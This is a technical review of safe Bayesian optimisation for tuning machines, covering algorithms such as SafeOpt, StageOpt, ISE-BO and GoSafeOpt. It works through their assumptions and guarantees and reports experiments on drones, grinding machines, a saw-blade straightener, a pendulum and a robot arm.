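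The first three flights used gains close to the seed. Later flights tried more widely spaced gains and enlarged the safe set, and towards the end the search tested finer variations around the best gains. No flight fell below the performance threshold. The final controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly.

The researchers did not flight-test a search that could leave the safe set. They point out that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with k₁ = k₂ = 0.1, the corner of the grid farthest from the seed, where the model was least certain and the controller is unstable. This argument follows from the selection rule and is convincing for that first trial, but it does not show how many violations an ordinary search would have caused or whether it would have found a better controller.

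### A crash with the wrong limit

In 2016 Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the algorithm to limits that are separate from performance. They called it SafeOpt-MC, for "multiple constraints", and tested it on the same type of drone with a nonlinear controller. This controller requests the acceleration

a = (r − x)/λ² + 2ζ(v_r − v)/λ,

where v_r is the velocity of the target. The settings to be tuned were the time constant λ and the damping ratio ζ, starting from λ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. A shorter time constant makes the drone react more strongly. With a position error of one metre and no difference in velocity, the requested acceleration is 1.2 m/s² for λ = 0.9 and 11.1 m/s² for λ = 0.3.

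Performance now depended only on the position error during a one-metre move. In one run, the researchers again used a minimum performance as the only limit. The algorithm came to classify time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Such aggressive control amplifies measurement noise, and the run ended in a serious crash.

Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the crash to the choice of performance measure. In the first experiment, the measure included the control input and so penalised aggressive controllers. When only position error is measured, faster reactions improve performance until the drone crashes and performance drops abruptly. A Gaussian process predicts similar results for similar settings, so it cannot predict such a drop from earlier flights.

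They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity at any moment. The one-metre move is hard to do with less than 0.4, so the limit left little room. This time the algorithm tried higher damping instead of ever shorter time constants, and it stopped expanding the safe set before it broke a limit. Both runs used SafeOpt-MC, so the crash does not measure the risk of an unconstrained search. The drone crashed because the first run's limit did not cover what made it dangerous.

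In further flights, the drone followed a circle of one-metre radius at 1 m/s. Every trial stayed within the limits of 0.5 radians per second for angular velocity and 0.2 metres for root-mean-square position error. The researchers then added speed to the model by multiplying two kernels, as König and colleagues later did for changing loads. They repeatedly raised the speed to the highest value at which they could use the model to certify at least one controller, and eventually reached 1.8 m/s. The best controllers at that speed were less aggressive than those at 1 m/s. Any higher speed would have broken the limit on position error.

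### What the guarantee assumes

The proof outlined earlier covers the safety of every trial and the quality of the final output, but it rests on several assumptions. One is that the seed is actually safe, since there are no earlier data to support the first trial.

Performance and the limited quantities must also be regular enough for the kernel, as measured by a norm. For a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, the norm depends on their heights and how they overlap. If the kernel's own peak is 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. The user must know an upper bound B on the norm. The theorem makes no assumption about how likely different functions are, so it applies even if an opponent chooses the function within that bound. For smooth kernels, a bounded norm also limits the slope.

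Measurement noise must average zero and be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors become rare at least as quickly as under a bell curve of some fixed width. This includes noise spread evenly between two values, but excludes noise from sensors that occasionally produce arbitrarily large errors.

Finally, the confidence bounds must be wide enough. In full, the two-part formula for β at trial n is

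β_n = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ measures the noise and γ is the most information that the measurements before trial n could have provided about the unknown functions. With B = 2, σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, for example, β_n is about 3.6.

The proof also limits the number of trials. Let m be the number of modelled quantities and N the number of settings reachable from the seed if measurements were exact. The result holds from the first n for which

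n / (β_n² γ_mn) ≥ 8(N + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σ²)),

where γ_mn is the most information that mn measurements could provide. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large, so the bound on the number of trials grows at least fourfold. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed neither B nor ε in this way for their flights. They used β = 2, and they note that a constant value roughly corresponds to limiting the risk per trial, not over the whole search.

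They also chose the kernel's parameters before the flights and left them unchanged. Engineers usually fit such parameters to the data, but here the algorithm selects the data itself, and bounds fitted in this way may not contain the true function. A short length scale is the cautious choice, but it requires more trials. Without a known slope, the proof that every trial is safe still holds, but it is difficult to prove that the search will explore everything it could safely reach.

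### Why a better setting can stay out of reach

The guarantee extends only to the reachable set, which grows from the seed as described earlier. Each step adds all settings x that satisfy

g(x′) + ε + L × d(x, x′) ≤ c

for some x′ already in the set, where d is the distance between the two. With several limits, x must pass this test for each of them. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the best setting may lie in a safe region that is separate from the region around the seed.

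Comparing two machines shows why a better algorithm would not solve this problem. In both, the vibration limit is 10, vibration changes by at most 3 between neighboring settings, and the seed is setting 1.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration of the first machine | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Vibration of the second machine | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

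On the first machine, settings 5 to 7 are safe, and 7 may be by far the best. But trials at settings 1 to 3 give identical results on both machines, so an algorithm that then ran setting 7 on the first machine would also run it on the second, where the vibration is twice the limit. To be safe on both, the algorithm has to stop at setting 3. It would need something more to reach settings 5 to 7 safely, such as a second safe seed in that region or a backup controller.

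### Computing the expanders

The search for expanders takes most of the computing time. For every safe setting, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement to the model and checks the settings outside the safe set again. Berkenkamp and colleagues shortened the search by checking safe settings from most to least uncertain and stopping at the first expander. They could also skip every setting less uncertain than the most uncertain possible optimum, because step 4 would not choose it. Choosing each setting took much less than a second on an ordinary laptop.

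That was for two settings. A grid with 100 values per setting has 10,000 points for two settings, a million for three and a trillion for six. Berkenkamp and colleagues described their algorithm as mostly suitable for problems with few parameters, because with many parameters the computation becomes heavy and a suitable model is hard to specify.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, later tuned six gains of an electric motor's controller at once. Their method, SafeCtrlBO, builds its kernel from functions of single gains and of groups of gains. It also skips the calculation of expanders and instead runs the most uncertain setting among those whose bound almost touches a limit. This simpler rule reduced the time per trial from about 48 to 28 seconds. It approximates a search for the outermost expanders,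 and picks the same settings only under certain geometric conditions.

### Expanding first, optimising afterwards

SafeOpt decides before every trial whether to expand the safe set or to look for the optimum. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, separates the two tasks. In the first stage, it runs the most uncertain expander in each trial until the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance or a fixed number of trials is used up. In the second stage, it runs the safe setting with the highest upper bound on performance.

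Separating the two stages helps when performance and safety are hard to compare or when different people or instruments measure them. In spinal cord stimulation, a therapy for spinal cord injuries, the first stage could consist only of asking the patient whether a stimulus is comfortable, and its benefit could be measured in the second. The second stage can also use preferences, where the patient only says which of two stimuli is better. Sui and colleagues report that in their clinical experiments StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulus.

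However, if the best setting lies well inside the safe set, many of the first-stage trials are unnecessary. In the table with settings A to D, StageOpt would run D and then perhaps E and its neighbors before comparing B with C. GoOSE instead expands the safe set only towards settings that look promising.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the real motor, in five runs of 100 trials each. They used versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt that do not need a grid. SafeCtrlBO, like StageOpt, expands the safe set first.

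| Method | Best performance score | Threshold violations in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 11.7 | – |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 21.4 | 39 |
| StageOpt without a grid | 23.7 | 61 |
| SafeCtrlBO | 28.8 | 39 |

In most of SafeCtrlBO's violations, performance fell below the required minimum. In a smaller number, the motor's speed settled too far from its target. Wang and colleagues regard both limits as soft, and they observed no violation of the limit on control energy, which protects the hardware. The violations occurred mainly during expansion, when the search deliberately tests the edge of its safe set. StageOpt had the most violations, but SafeCtrlBO had no more than SafeOpt, so the order of the stages alone does not explain the difference.

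Under the definition of anytime safety used here, breaking a soft limit is still a violation if the engineer declared that limit as a constraint. All three methods were designed to prevent such violations with high probability, but none prevented them on this motor. The quadrotor's 30 flights without a violation are therefore weak evidence of safety on other machines. Wang and colleagues advise against relying on safe Bayesian optimisation alone to protect platforms such as drones.

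### Choosing trials for their information

A trial at a setting with a wide interval may reveal little about neighboring settings if the sensor is very noisy there. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024; final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) therefore choose trials by how much they are likely to reveal about the safety of other settings.

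Let p be the probability, according to the model, that a setting z is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H(z) is highest, at 0.69, when p is 50%, and falls to 0.06 when p is 1%. For each safe setting x, the algorithm, called ISE-BO, calculates the largest expected reduction in H(z), over all z, from a trial at x. It also calculates how much the trial would reveal about the best performance available in the safe set. It then runs the safe setting that scores highest on either measure. ISE-BO needs neither a grid nor a maximum slope.

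In simulation, Bottero and colleagues compared ISE-BO with three other methods on 50 random pairs of performance and safety functions of two variables, with 100 trials for each pair. ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well. A search that stayed within the safe set but chose trials only for information about the optimum did very badly. It did not test the edge of the safe set where performance was poor, so it never found the better settings beyond. SafeOpt's trials of expanders are therefore necessary in general, even though some turn out to be wasted.

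The fourth method used the same search for the optimum but was not restricted to the safe set. It found the best settings quickly, but its trials were unsafe several hundred times as often as those of SafeOpt or ISE-BO. (The table gives the rates as 0.379% and 0.001%, but these numbers are probably fractions, which would mean that about 38% of the unrestricted search's trials were unsafe.) The quadrotor flights included no such comparison, and this one used only simulated functions drawn from the kind of model that the algorithms assume.

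ISE-BO had a clearer advantage when noise varied across the range. In problems with four and six variables, it needed fewer trials than SafeOpt-type methods, which ignore noise when they select a trial. In another test, SafeOpt had to pass a stretch where the safety function came very close to the limit, and it was slow unless the user had chosen a suitable slope value.

Bottero and colleagues also mention ITL, a method that other researchers developed independently in 2024. The user specifies the function values of interest, and the algorithm runs the trial that provides the most information about them. If those are the values at the possible optima and trials are limited to safe settings, ITL becomes a form of safe Bayesian optimisation.

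ISE-BO searches over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables in that calculation. For problems with many settings, it therefore limits trials to a randomly chosen line. Its proof of safety relies on the same assumptions about the kernel and the noise as SafeOpt's.

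## Grinding and straightening machines: test runs and series production

In a factory, a trial uses up material or shapes a part that a customer has ordered, so the consequences of a violation depend on where the tuning takes place. Researchers have tuned one grinding machine on test pieces and another during series production at Mercedes-Benz. A third group built software for a saw-blade straightening machine that keeps tuning itself with every blade.

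### Twelve trials on carbide inserts

In *Self-Optimizing Grinding Machines using Gaussian Process Models and Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Maier, Rupenyan and colleagues (2020) tuned a machine that grinds tungsten carbide cutting inserts, the small replaceable tips of machining tools. They varied the feed rate between 10 and 40 mm per minute and the cutting speed between 12 and 30 metres per second to find the lowest production cost per insert.

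That cost has two parts, grinding time and dressing. Machine time costs 100 units of money an hour, and the two sides of an insert together need 4.5 mm of feed. When the grinding wheel goes dull, the machine has to dress it, restoring its surface with a second wheel. Each dressing costs about 1.05 units in time and wear, shared among the inserts that the wheel grinds before the next dressing. At a feed rate of 11.7 mm per minute with one dressing every 7.5 inserts, grinding costs 0.64 units per insert and dressing 0.14, for a total of 0.78. A feed rate of 30 mm per minute would reduce the grinding cost to 0.25 units, but if the wheel then went dull after a single insert, the total would rise to 1.30.

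The first limit was on temperature, because too much heat where the wheel meets the workpiece causes grinding burn, a change in the structure of the material. Four optical fibres in the rotating wheel carried radiation from the contact zone to a pyrometer, which infers temperature from it. Maier and colleagues averaged the ten highest readings of each sensor and then averaged the sensors. They set the limit at 585 °C because this value had separated burnt from unburnt surfaces without error in earlier tests on 194 insert sides. They had not calibrated the sensor, so the figure is only relative, but it is enough to detect burn with the same equipment. The second limit was a surface roughness of 230 nanometres. They measured roughness with a fine stylus after grinding.

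The search used constrained Bayesian optimisation with the same selection rule as on the axis drive. It had no safe seed, so it began with two random settings, both of which broke the limits. For the third trial, the algorithm chose a high cutting speed and a low feed rate, which met both limits. Trials 4, 7 and 9 explored settings where the model's predictions were uncertain. They were expensive, and such trials often broke the limits too. The search met its stopping rule after 12 trials, at least two of which broke the limits. Trial 10 gave the best measured result, with a feed rate of 11.7 mm per minute and a cutting speed of 24.3 metres per second.

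In each trial, the machine dressed its wheel and then ground inserts at one setting until the temperature passed the limit or it had finished eight inserts. Maier and colleagues used this procedure to find out how long the wheel stayed usable. The temperature constraint applied only to the first side ground after dressing, so a trial could satisfy it and still burn an insert. This happened in the tenth trial, where 15 sides stayed below 585 °C and the sixteenth did not. A safe search with the same constraint and the same kind of trial would also have burnt inserts. To prevent that, the engineer would have to apply the limit to every side and end each trial before the wheel was dull, which would leave the exact dressing interval unknown.

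### The price of a more certain final setting

Maier and colleagues let the user choose how likely the final setting should be to meet each limit. After 12 trials, they used the model to find the cheapest setting that would meet each limit with the chosen probability.

| Required probability for each limit | Feed rate (mm/min) | Cutting speed (m/s) | Predicted cost per insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 | 23.8 | 0.78 |
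| 84.1% | 11.8 | 25.2 | 0.83 |
| 97.7% | 11.4 | 26.8 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 11.6 | 28.8 | 1.08 |

Raising the probability from 50% to 99.9% increases the predicted cost by 38%. The extra certainty comes mainly from a higher cutting speed, which makes the surface smoother. Maier and colleagues suggest a high probability for aircraft parts and a lower one for disposable products.

They used the 50% level to judge whether the search had converged. A setting with only a 50% probability of meeting a limit is not safe, so constrained optimisation alone does not provide output-only safety. The user also has to require a high probability for the final setting. If the model is right, requiring 99.9% for each of the two limits keeps the risk of breaking either to at most 0.2%.

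Later work on thermal cutting, a related process, has reduced the number of trials. *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Transfer Learning for Online Machine Parameter Optimization* (2025) uses data from similar tasks to give the search a better start. In a demonstration, six iterations reduce the burr, the rough ridge left on a cut edge, until it is barely visible. Each iteration on a production machine still produces waste and takes energy, material and time, whether or not it breaks a limit.

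### Widening the permitted range at Mercedes-Benz

In *Demand-Oriented Optimization of Machine Tools*, Can, El-Rahhal and colleagues (2024) tuned a grinding machine while it was producing parts at Mercedes-Benz. They reduced its energy demand by 15% and report that they never compromised process safety. The group included researchers from Fraunhofer IPK, a German institute for production technology.

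The method used by Can and colleagues begins with a limited range of permitted operating settings and widens it step by step. To decide whether to widen the range, it predicts the effect on overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how well a machine is used. A Bayesian optimiser looks for the best operating point. The permitted range has a similar role to the safe set in SafeOpt, but the method forecasts the machine's productivity instead of a single physical quantity such as vibration. As a further safeguard, Can and colleagues set clear decision rules and verified them statistically, so that the risk could be measured.

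Overall equipment effectiveness is the product of three shares:

effectiveness = availability × performance × quality.

Availability is the share of operating time in which the machine produces, performance reflects how much of that time it uses without short stops, and quality is the share of good parts. Multiplying values of 90%, 95% and 99% gives an overall figure of 84.6%. If availability rises to 92% and quality falls to 97%, the overall figure rises slightly to 84.8%, although the share of defective parts has tripled.

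An earlier Fraunhofer paper, *A Practical Approach to Realize a Closed Loop Energy Demand Optimization* (2023), therefore sets separate limits on quality, cycle time and technical availability. On a machine grinding camshafts in series production, the search varied the pressure of the coolant pump, and probes in the machine measured every camshaft. New pressure values took effect only between production cycles, so that engineers could trace a change in the parts to a change in the setting. The machine's controller was to reject invalid values.

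The search discarded any setting that pushed one of the three quantities outside its permitted range, but only after the machine had run with that setting. Can and colleagues' forecasts are meant to address this by assessing a wider range of settings before the machine uses them.

The camshaft machine used about 12% less energy after tuning. Its power consumption changed almost linearly with the setting over the range tested. In such a case, the best setting lies at the edge of the permitted range, and further savings depend on how far the engineer can safely widen that range. Can, El-Rahhal and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning in der Serienfertigung* that a different kind of learning algorithm also saved up to 12% of the electricity used by a machine in a Mercedes-Benz engine and component plant. They note that AI methods often fail to meet the process-safety requirements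 of series production.

Process safety in these studies mainly means that the machine keeps making good parts on time. Checking for this can miss damage that builds up slowly. The tests on the camshaft machine showed nothing abnormal, but according to the 2023 Fraunhofer paper, medium- and long-term effects, such as those on tool life, still need investigation.

Series production has one statistical advantage, because the same setting can produce many nearly identical parts. Suppose the next widening is allowed only once a defect rate above 1% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. If the parts are independent, the machine needs 299 good parts in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. A laboratory could hardly do that many runs per setting, while a busy production line may manage them in a few shifts. But these parts are real products, and if the true defect rate were 1%, about three of the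 299 would be defective on average.

### A saw-blade straightener that keeps learning

A saw blade cuts well only if it has the right shape and tension. The HAMMERHEAD 3000, made by Kohlbacher, measures a blade and presses it at selected points until both are right. An expert usually has to tune four pressure limits, two for the back of the blade and two for its general tension. Commissioning can take several days, and the machine may need tuning again years later if the steel supplier changes.

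De Blasi, Bahrami and colleagues (2023), in *Safe contextual Bayesian optimization integrated in industrial control for self-learning machines*, gave this job to a safe search running on the machine's industrial controller. The conditions change with every blade, so the model predicts performance from the four settings together with two measurements of the blade, its overall tension and the tension of its back. It multiplies one kernel for the settings by another for the conditions, as König and colleagues had done for the axis drive. Each type of blade has its own model. A cycle lasts 15 to 25 minutes and proceeds as follows:

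1. The machine measures the blade, which tells the software the current conditions.
2. The software predicts the performance of candidate settings from earlier results under similar conditions.
3. It certifies the settings whose lower confidence bound, with β = 3, is above the minimum performance.
4. If it can certify none, it uses a default setting so gentle that it has hardly any effect even on thin steel.
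5. If there are certified settings, it chooses a trial as SafeOpt does, provided that this trial promises enough information. Otherwise it runs the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance.
6. The machine works the blade, measures it again and adds the result to the model.

The minimum performance is the point where the machine can no longer correct the blade's shape in a targeted way. De Blasi and colleagues recommend setting the threshold slightly above this point to leave a margin.

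The default setting also takes over if the calculation is too slow. The program that moves the machine runs on its own processor cores, and the learning software cannot interrupt it. If the learning software fails, the process should therefore become less efficient but not stop.

### Which old results to discard

Every cycle adds a measurement, and the computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. De Blasi and colleagues therefore limit how many the model may use for one decision. The software first ignores measurements more than three length scales away, where the correlation is only about 0.01. If too many remain, it repeatedly finds the two measurements closest to each other and discards the less informative one until the number is within the limit.

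Discarding the oldest result would be simpler, but it could remove the only result for a kind of blade that the machine may process just once a year. If the software discards too much, it may no longer be able to certify any setting for those conditions and has to return to the default.

Removing a measurement can only increase the model's uncertainty, which supports the argument by De Blasi and colleagues that a model with fewer data is more conservative. However, the predicted performance can rise if the discarded result was a bad one, and a setting could then become certified. A large error is less likely because the model keeps a nearby result. In simulations with five test functions, ten runs each, discarding data did not lead to any violation.

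The model keeps old results, and some may no longer be true, for example if the press wears out and the measurements of the blade do not reveal it. König and colleagues' model of the axis drive, by contrast, gave older data less weight.

### From 45 cycles to two

De Blasi and colleagues tested the machine on three types of blade. A blade counted as finished when the deviations in both blade and back tension were below 15%.

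| Blade thickness | Cycles needed for each blade in turn |
|---|---|
| 0.9 mm | 23, 10, 13, 11, 7, 4, 4, 4 |
| 1.0 mm | 31, 2 |
| 1.2 mm | 45, 6, 13, 8, 11, 10, 2, 2 |

The first blade of the thickest type took 45 cycles, or 11 to 19 hours of work, and the last took well under an hour. Thicker blades needed more cycles at first because the same gentle default has less effect on them. De Blasi and colleagues suggest setting the default according to blade thickness.

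The blades did not all start with the same shape, so part of the difference in their cycle counts is not due to learning. The two blades of the 1.0 mm type were very similar, which helps explain the drop from 31 cycles to two. There was no control group of later blades straightened with the default alone or by an expert. Still, the number of cycles fell for all three types, and the low values at the end of the two longer series are hard to explain without learning.

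The evidence on safety is less detailed, because De Blasi and colleagues report the number of cycles on the real machine but not the number of violations. They state that the learning caused no material costs, which suggests that it ruined no blades. They recommend the method only for fine-tuning processes that already have an acceptable default.

### Who bears a bad trial

In Maier and colleagues' study, violations during the search affected only test inserts, which were not meant for customers. The twelve trials used at most eight inserts each, or 96 in total. Under these conditions, accepting violations in return for a faster search can be reasonable.

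On a production line, the same violation would spoil goods, and inspection would determine whether a bad part reached the customer. Wegener, Krajnik and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Grinding*, call grinding burn the most feared damage in grinding. The usual tests take place away from the machine, so a bad setting can produce more burnt parts before anyone notices. Wegener and colleagues describe a newer system that detects burn from sensor signals while ball screw spindles are being ground. Its accuracy is 99%, so it would still misjudge about ten parts in a thousand. While the researchers were training it in a running workshop, the workshop etched every part to check for burn, because the parts were relevant to safety. Inspecting every part protects the customer from a bad trial, but the manufacturer still loses the burnt parts.

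The production line can be disrupted even when each part is good. De Blasi's dissertation, *Machine Learning for Industrial Process Optimization* (2022), rejects random experiments in production because unscheduled downtime causes serious financial losses. It defines "safe" as always keeping to the quality standards of the process. It separately requires that the machine's decisions never pose a threat.

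The two requirements need different limits. A burnt insert is equally useless whether the temperature was 590 or 800 °C, so for quality it is enough to know that a trial crossed the limit. Hot grinding can also set the oil on fire, so for fire safety it matters how far the temperature rises. Maier and colleagues observed burn at lower temperatures than ignition, so their quality limit also served as an early warning of fire. But constrained optimisation permits trials beyond that limit, and counting violations does not show how close any trial came to ignition. A fire limit would have to hold in every trial and stop the machine before ignition, rather than be checked against an average after the run.

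Machine builders usually leave part of this protection to equipment that does not depend on the search. Fraunhofer IPK's *Safe Processes, Strong Results* describes how a tool extension can come loose, fly off and endanger people nearby. Researchers shot standardised projectiles at 105 polycarbonate machine-tool windows to measure how strong an impact they withstand. Such a window protects the operator from fragments thrown off in a bad trial, whatever setting the algorithm chose, as long as the impact is not stronger than the window can withstand.

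Poor quality can also become a physical danger later. Fraunhofer IPK points out that if a crankshaft or a housing fails in a car, the accident can kill someone. In that case, a bad trial on the grinding machine harms a driver rather than the operator or the production line. When engineers choose limits for a safety-relevant part, they therefore have to consider how it will be used as well as what happens inside the machine.

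### Continual tuning without a final output

The saw-blade straightener has no planned last trial. While its learning mode is on, any cycle may change the model and therefore its next choice, so there is no single final output to certify. Each trial also shapes a blade intended for use, which makes it an output too, so requiring safe outputs means requiring safe trials.

De Blasi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the needs of production. They describe searches that only need a safe optimum, searches that must avoid a violation in every action, and conservative methods, which judge safety by cumulative performance. Conservative methods allow a bad trial, even one that bends a blade beyond repair, if the total remains good enough. The researchers consider only searches that avoid a violation in every action suitable for most self-tuning industrial machines, because production has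 to be satisfactory all the time.

A search that never ends also makes the total risk harder to limit. With β fixed at 3, a setting at the edge of the safe set has about a 0.13% risk of a violation if the model is right. A machine that runs 24 cycles a day on 250 days a year would have about eight violations in its 6,000 yearly cycles if every cycle used such a setting. Most trials should lie further inside the safe set, so the true number would probably be lower, but the total would keep growing as long as the machine learned.

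To keep the total risk at 1% forever, the permitted risk per trial has to shrink fast enough for the infinite sum to stay at 1%. One possibility is to let it fall with the square of the trial number t:

δ_t = 0.01 × 6 / (π²t²).

By trial 1,000, this allows a risk of only six in a billion, which corresponds to β ≈ 5.7. For the same data, the bounds are then almost twice as wide as with β = 3, so the machine may have to fall back on its default more often.

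De Blasi and colleagues provide a mode for daily use that always picks the setting with the highest lower bound on performance. If an engineer uses this mode and stops the model from learning, the final result is a fixed rule that assigns a setting to each blade condition. An inspector could test and certify that rule over the range of blades the machine is supposed to handle. The certificate would no longer apply if the machine wore out or the steel changed, which are the changes that continued learning was meant to handle.

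If learning continues, the inspector has to assess the procedure that chooses the settings, including its default and how it detects its own errors. This also affects any legal assessment required before the machine is sold. Wegener and colleagues describe a grinding machine that uses a learned model to correct the position errors that arise as it warms up. Touch probes regularly measure the actual errors, and the machine recalibrates the model if it no longer predicts them accurately enough. These measurements give the engineer evidence about the current model, but they do not establish that the parts ground since the previous check are accurate.

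Full autonomy is still rare in grinding. According to Wegener and colleagues, modern learning systems for choosing grinding settings are only now close to industrial use. One commercial system for gear grinding, Reishauer's ARGUS, can propose and optimise processes and learns from the company's machines across the market, but only with human interaction.

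## A pendulum and a robot arm: reaching better settings beyond an unsafe region

SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can reach from its safe seed. A better one may lie in a second safe region, separated from the first by settings that break the limit. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) reached such a region on a real pendulum. Its algorithm runs settings that it cannot certify as safe, monitors the machine during the run and switches to a backup controller before the machine crosses a limit.

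Suppose a robot arm follows a path beside a wall 50 mm away. The setting is the arm's stiffness, from 1 to 7, and at medium stiffness the arm swings. The engineer knows that the largest deviation changes by at most 22 mm from one setting to the next, but has not seen these numbers:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation towards the wall (mm) | 20 | 28 | 40 | 62 | 44 | 30 | 22 |
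| Average error (mm) | 12 | 10 | 9 | collision | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A search that starts from setting 1 as its safe seed and runs only certified settings gets as far as setting 3. After that trial, the deviation at setting 4 could still be 62 mm, so setting 4 can't be certified and the search ends with an average error of 9 mm. Setting 6 would reduce that error by more than half.

The earlier comparison of two machines showed that no algorithm can safely cross such a gap if it learns the result only after the trial ends. But sensors can measure the arm's position many times during a trial, and software can stop the trial early.

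### Crossing the gap step by step

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, developed the method further. It relies on the machine's state, which means the positions and speeds that determine how it will move next. Their version works as follows:

1. Search the current safe region as SafeOpt does. In every run, record the states that the machine passes through, together with the setting in use.
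2. When there is little left to learn in this region, choose the most uncertain setting outside the safe set.
3. Run it from the usual starting position and compare each measured state with the recorded ones.
4. If the machine moves too far from the recorded states, switch to the recorded setting that leaves the largest margin. Put the setting under trial on a list of interrupted settings.
5. If the run finishes without a switch, add the setting to the safe set and return to step 1, now in the new region.

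The search ends when every setting is either in the safe set or on the list.

The records in step 1 provide the backup controllers. If the arm once passed through a state at setting 2 and then stayed clear of the wall, switching to setting 2 in that state will keep it clear again, however the arm got there. One safe run therefore provides a backup for every state along its path.

In the example, the search could proceed like this:

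| Trial | Setting | Certified beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | 20, 28 and 40 mm |
| 4 | 7 | no | 22 mm, run completed |
| 5 | 6 | yes, from setting 7 | 30 mm |
| 6 | 5 | no, could reach 52 mm | 44 mm, run completed |
| 7 | 4 | no | interrupted before the wall |

The search returns setting 6, and the arm has never touched the wall.

### When to switch

An uncertified run may continue as long as there is a recorded state s′, with its setting a, for which

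m(a) ≥ L × (d(s, s′) + Ξ).

Here m(a) is the guaranteed margin to the limit over a complete run with setting a, and d(s, s′) is the distance between the current state s and the recorded state s′. L is the most the margin can shrink per unit of distance, and Ξ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement.

For simplicity, let the state be the arm's deviation alone, with L = 1 and Ξ = 5 mm. With setting 1, the arm deviated by up to 20 mm and kept a margin of 30 mm, so a run may continue up to 20 + 30 − 5 = 45 mm. Suppose the trial at setting 4 gives successive readings of 38, 43 and 47 mm. The run continues at 43 mm, but at 47 mm the software switches to setting 1, which keeps the arm at least 30 − (47 − 20) = 3 mm from the wall.

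Sukhija and colleagues' proof follows the same two steps. Before the switch, the reserve Ξ covers whatever happens between two measurements. After the switch, the backup's margin covers the rest of the run. Under SafeOpt's assumptions, all trials are therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

The argument works only for limits that apply to each moment separately. Suppose a motor may absorb 100 joules of heat per run. If it absorbs 60 before the switch and 70 under the backup, each part is within the limit, but the total of 130 joules exceeds it.

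An interrupted setting may still be safe, because the algorithm may only have lacked a backup for the states the setting led to. Once the algorithm has recorded more states, it checks the interrupted settings again and may retry some of them. It is certain to come close to the best safe setting in the whole range only if that setting eventually becomes reachable in this way.

The original GoSafe collected its backups in a separate stage between the local and the global search, where it started the machine from other states to learn from which ones known settings could recover it. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scalable Safe Exploration for Global Optimization of Dynamical Systems*, an earlier version of the GoSafeOpt paper, that this suits only simple machines. The number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and somebody has to put the machine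 into each starting state. The method is already difficult to use with more than three variables, counting settings and states together.

GoSafeOpt avoids this stage, but it may have fewer backups and so interrupt more runs. Sukhija and colleagues expect this drawback to be small in practice, because good controllers tend to pass through mostly the same states as other safe controllers.

### The pendulum

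Baumann and colleagues used a Furuta pendulum, the same kind of device on which Tokmak and colleagues later tested their safe search. They tuned two gains between 0 and 1, one applied to the angle of the rod and one to the angle of the rotating arm. Both angles had to stay below 90 degrees. Performance was the average over the run of

1 − (0.8|θ| + 0.2|α|)/π,

where θ is the rod's angle from upright and α is the arm's angle from its target. A rod constantly 5 degrees off and an arm 20 degrees off would score about 0.96.

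The search first ran 20 trials exactly as SafeOpt would, then 100 more to collect backups. It tried uncertified gains only after that. Most of these trials ended in a switch to a backup, but eventually one ran to the end and revealed a second safe region. The best controller there was slightly better than the best one in the first region. Over several repetitions of the whole search, the rod never fell.

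For comparison, Baumann and colleagues ran constrained Bayesian optimisation twice, and it found a controller of similar quality after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. The difference does not come from the selection rule alone, because they also gave its model a length scale ten times as long to make it explore faster. Still, the choice for this pendulum is fairly clearly between several failures in under 30 trials and none in well over 120. Because the gain is so slight, an engineer might reasonably stop after SafeOpt's 20 trials.

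An interrupted trial leaves a gap in the data because nobody knows how the setting would have performed. Baumann and colleagues filled the gap with zeros for both performance and margin. Stenger and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that a fixed penalty can create an abrupt drop at the edge of the failed region, which a Gaussian process models poorly. Another approach is to fill the gap with a pessimistic prediction from the model. GoSafeOpt leaves interrupted trials out of its model and keeps only the list.

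### The robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. Its controller makes the hand behave as if springs and dampers connected it to the target position. The state had six dimensions, three for the hand's position and three for its velocity, which is too many for the original GoSafe.

| Task | Settings tuned | Runs and trials | Violations, GoSafeOpt | Violations, SafeOpt or its variant |
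|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target (simulated) | 2 | 20 runs of 200 | about 0.1% of trials | 0 |
| Follow a path (simulated) | 4 | 20 runs of 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a path beside a wall (real arm) | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | 0 | 0 |

GoSafeOpt found a better controller than the comparison method in all three tasks. In the two path-following tasks, the comparison method was SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger numbers of settings.

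The first task gives the clearest evidence of a separate safe region, because the researchers could test a whole grid of settings in simulation and see the region. SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed, which was already close to the best setting in its own region. GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best performance on the grid.

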